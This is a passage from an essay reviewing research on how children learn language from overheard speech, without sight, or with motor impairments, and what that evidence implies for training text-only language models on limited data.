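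*Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* cites this case and Kuhl and colleagues' experiment as evidence that children can't acquire a language from television, but that conclusion is too strong. The older brother had evidently learned some English, and his case can't show whether he needed a conversation partner or just more speech suited to his age. His case does fit earlier research, cited by Kuhl and colleagues, in which children learned individual words from television but not grammar.

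### Speech addressed to other people

Children can also learn words from conversations between other people. *Learning Words through Overhearing* (Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan, 2001) tested this with 88 two-year-olds. In the version with nouns, an experimenter took four unfamiliar toys out of buckets, one at a time, and said "toma" three times before revealing a particular one. The experimenter played three rounds, either with the child or with another adult while the child watched. Children aged two and a half learned both nouns and verbs as well by overhearing as they did when addressed directly. Those who had just turned two learned nouns by overhearing, but their results with verbs were less clear. *Eighteen-month-olds learn novel words through overhearing* (Gampe, Liebal and Tomasello, 2012) extended this research to younger children.

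Overheard speech may even teach some words better than speech addressed to the child. A child who hears "you" only when somebody speaks to them might conclude that it is their name. Hearing other people call each other "you" corrects this mistake. Akhtar and colleagues cite a study in which second-born children, who overhear their parents talking to an older sibling, were more likely than first-born children to use pronouns correctly.

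Grammar also gives children clues to what a verb means. For example, "the girl is blicking the boy" suggests that one person is doing something to another. In an experiment by Arunachalam, reported in Boston University's *Study Finds Toddlers Can Learn Verbs Even in Non-Social Contexts*, two-year-olds heard new verbs in informative sentences and learned something about their meaning, even though they couldn't see the speakers. A text-only model gets the same kind of grammatical clue. But these toddlers already knew enough English to use it, so the experiment can't show how they learned their first words.

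In many communities, children overhear far more speech than people address to them. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) studied Tseltal Maya infants in southern Mexico, whose mothers carry them on their backs for most of the day. An earlier study found that in an hour, Tseltal children under three hear 3.6 minutes of speech addressed to them and 21 minutes addressed to others. Estimates of speech addressed to children in the United States and Canada are at least three times as high.

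Foushee and Srinivasan showed pairs of pictures to 21 infants aged 5 to 15 months while each infant's mother named one of the pictures. On average, the infants' share of looking time at a picture was 12 percentage points higher when the mother named it than when she named the other one. The difference was positive for all eight pairs of nouns and for 17 of the infants, and was similar to what researchers had found in the United States. But the infants might have learned these nouns from the little speech addressed to them.

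A second experiment was meant to rule this out by using greetings that Tseltal adults say only to one another. Eleven of the 15 infants in the main comparison looked more at the correct face, but the average effect across infants was not statistically significant. An analysis that included more of the data found a significant effect, but it treated each 20-millisecond slice of looking time as a separate observation, which probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

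Speech addressed to a child still seems to be more useful, minute for minute, than speech the child overhears. Schick and Stoll (2025), in *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, recorded 12 Shipibo-Konibo children in the Peruvian Amazon, aged one to four. The children heard 3.9 minutes of directed speech an hour and 16.3 minutes of other speech. A word's frequency in speech directed to a child was a better predictor of how often the child said it than its frequency in overheard speech. Overheard speech was a weak predictor before the age of two but a strong one afterwards. From that age, other children's speech predicted the child's words better than adults' speech did.

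This correlation doesn't have to come from learning. Schick and Stoll compared speech from the same recordings, and two people talking about a canoe will both say "canoe". But Foushee and Srinivasan note that other studies linked later vocabulary growth to the amount of directed speech and not to the amount of overheard speech.

Young children can therefore learn some words without being spoken to directly, though being spoken to helps. But Tseltal infants still spend their days in contact with their mothers and can often see what a conversation is about. None of these studies shows a child learning a first language from recordings alone, and the older brother's unusual sentences suggest that grammar may suffer most without conversation.

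### Blind children

Landau and Gleitman (1985), in *Language and Experience*, found that blind children learn to use words such as "look" and "see" sensibly, which suggests that children don't need to see what words refer to in order to learn them. Their main subject was Kelli, a girl who had been blind since soon after birth. When she was about three, an experimenter told her to "look up", and she kept her head still and reached upwards. Sighted children of the same age turned their faces up, even when wearing blindfolds. Kelli tapped an object when told that she could touch it but not look at it, and felt it all over when told that she could look at it.

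Kelli used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. She understood that other people look with their eyes, and she held an object out when somebody asked to see it. She later learned that physical objects have colours and ideas don't, although she had to ask sighted people what colour a particular thing was.

Landau and Gleitman concluded that Kelli could not have learned all this from the situations in which her mother used the words. They argued that sentence structure helped her. People look "at" things, for instance, and see "that" something has happened. The toddlers Arunachalam studied seem to have used the same kind of clue.

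Children can therefore learn grammar and much of the meaning of visual words without sight, although they need it to recognise red. Hearing isn't necessary either, since deaf children with signing parents learn a sign language at about the usual ages. But Kelli could hear, touch things and talk to her family, so her case doesn't show that a child could learn a language without perceiving the things people talk about.

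### Children with severe motor impairments

There is less evidence about bodily action. *Understanding Language Without Ability to Speak* (Lenneberg, 1962) describes an eight-year-old boy unable to speak since birth because of a motor disorder. He could follow spoken instructions and answer questions about a story by nodding. He had learned to understand English without ever saying a sentence that somebody could correct. However, he could still use his hands, and people could respond to his gestures.

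Sieratzki and Woll (2002), in *Toddling into Language*, studied young children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles and, in the form they studied, usually prevents children from ever walking. The children's language was ahead of their age. This counts against the idea that children must explore on foot to learn to talk, but many children with this form of the disease can sit, point and handle light objects. Severe cerebral palsy can restrict movement much more, but the evidence is harder to interpret because the brain injury that causes the condition may also affect language directly.

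Movement may still help most children. *Infant Language Development Is Related to the Acquisition of Walking* (Walle and Campos, 2014) found that walking infants knew more words than crawling infants of the same age. Walking may help partly by changing how people treat a child. Ethnographers report, for example, that Tseltal adults speak to children more once the children can walk.

These cases give no reason to think that learning grammar depends on walking or speaking. They don't show whether a child could learn language without any control over events, because even a child who can barely move can get a response by looking at something or crying.

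### From children to language models

Interaction may help children with problems that a text-only model doesn't have. An infant has to find words in a continuous stream of sound and decide what to pay attention to, and an adult's gaze or a well-timed answer can help with both. A model receives text already divided into tokens and trains on all of it. Kuhl and colleagues tested whether infants could tell two consonants apart, which a text-only model never has to do.

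A large amount of text may also replace some of what interaction provides. A child who hears "gimme bear" for the first time may need to see an outstretched hand to guess what it means. A model can learn from thousands of sentences containing "gimme" and the text around them. A five-year-old who has heard 6 million words has far fewer examples, so interaction could be necessary for that child but not for a model with more than a million times as much text.

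For similar reasons, a blind child's success doesn't prove that text is enough for a model. Kelli had touch, hearing, a family and whatever abilities evolution gives every infant, none of which a model has in pretraining.

According to Wilcox and colleagues, a model's success can show that people could learn a rule without inborn knowledge of language, but only if the model had no more examples of the rule than a child gets. *Large Language Models Demonstrate the Potential of Statistical Learning in Language* (2023) proposes using large models to find out how much of human language ability can come from linguistic experience alone. By Wilcox and colleagues' standard, a model trained on trillions of words can't be used to answer that question for children.

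The evidence from children is most relevant to models trained on 100 million words or fewer, because they have less text to make up for a lack of interaction. At that scale, the text-based teachers in the BabyLM experiments have so far improved the models' grammar very little. But unlike a child's caregivers, those teachers did not share the learner's surroundings.
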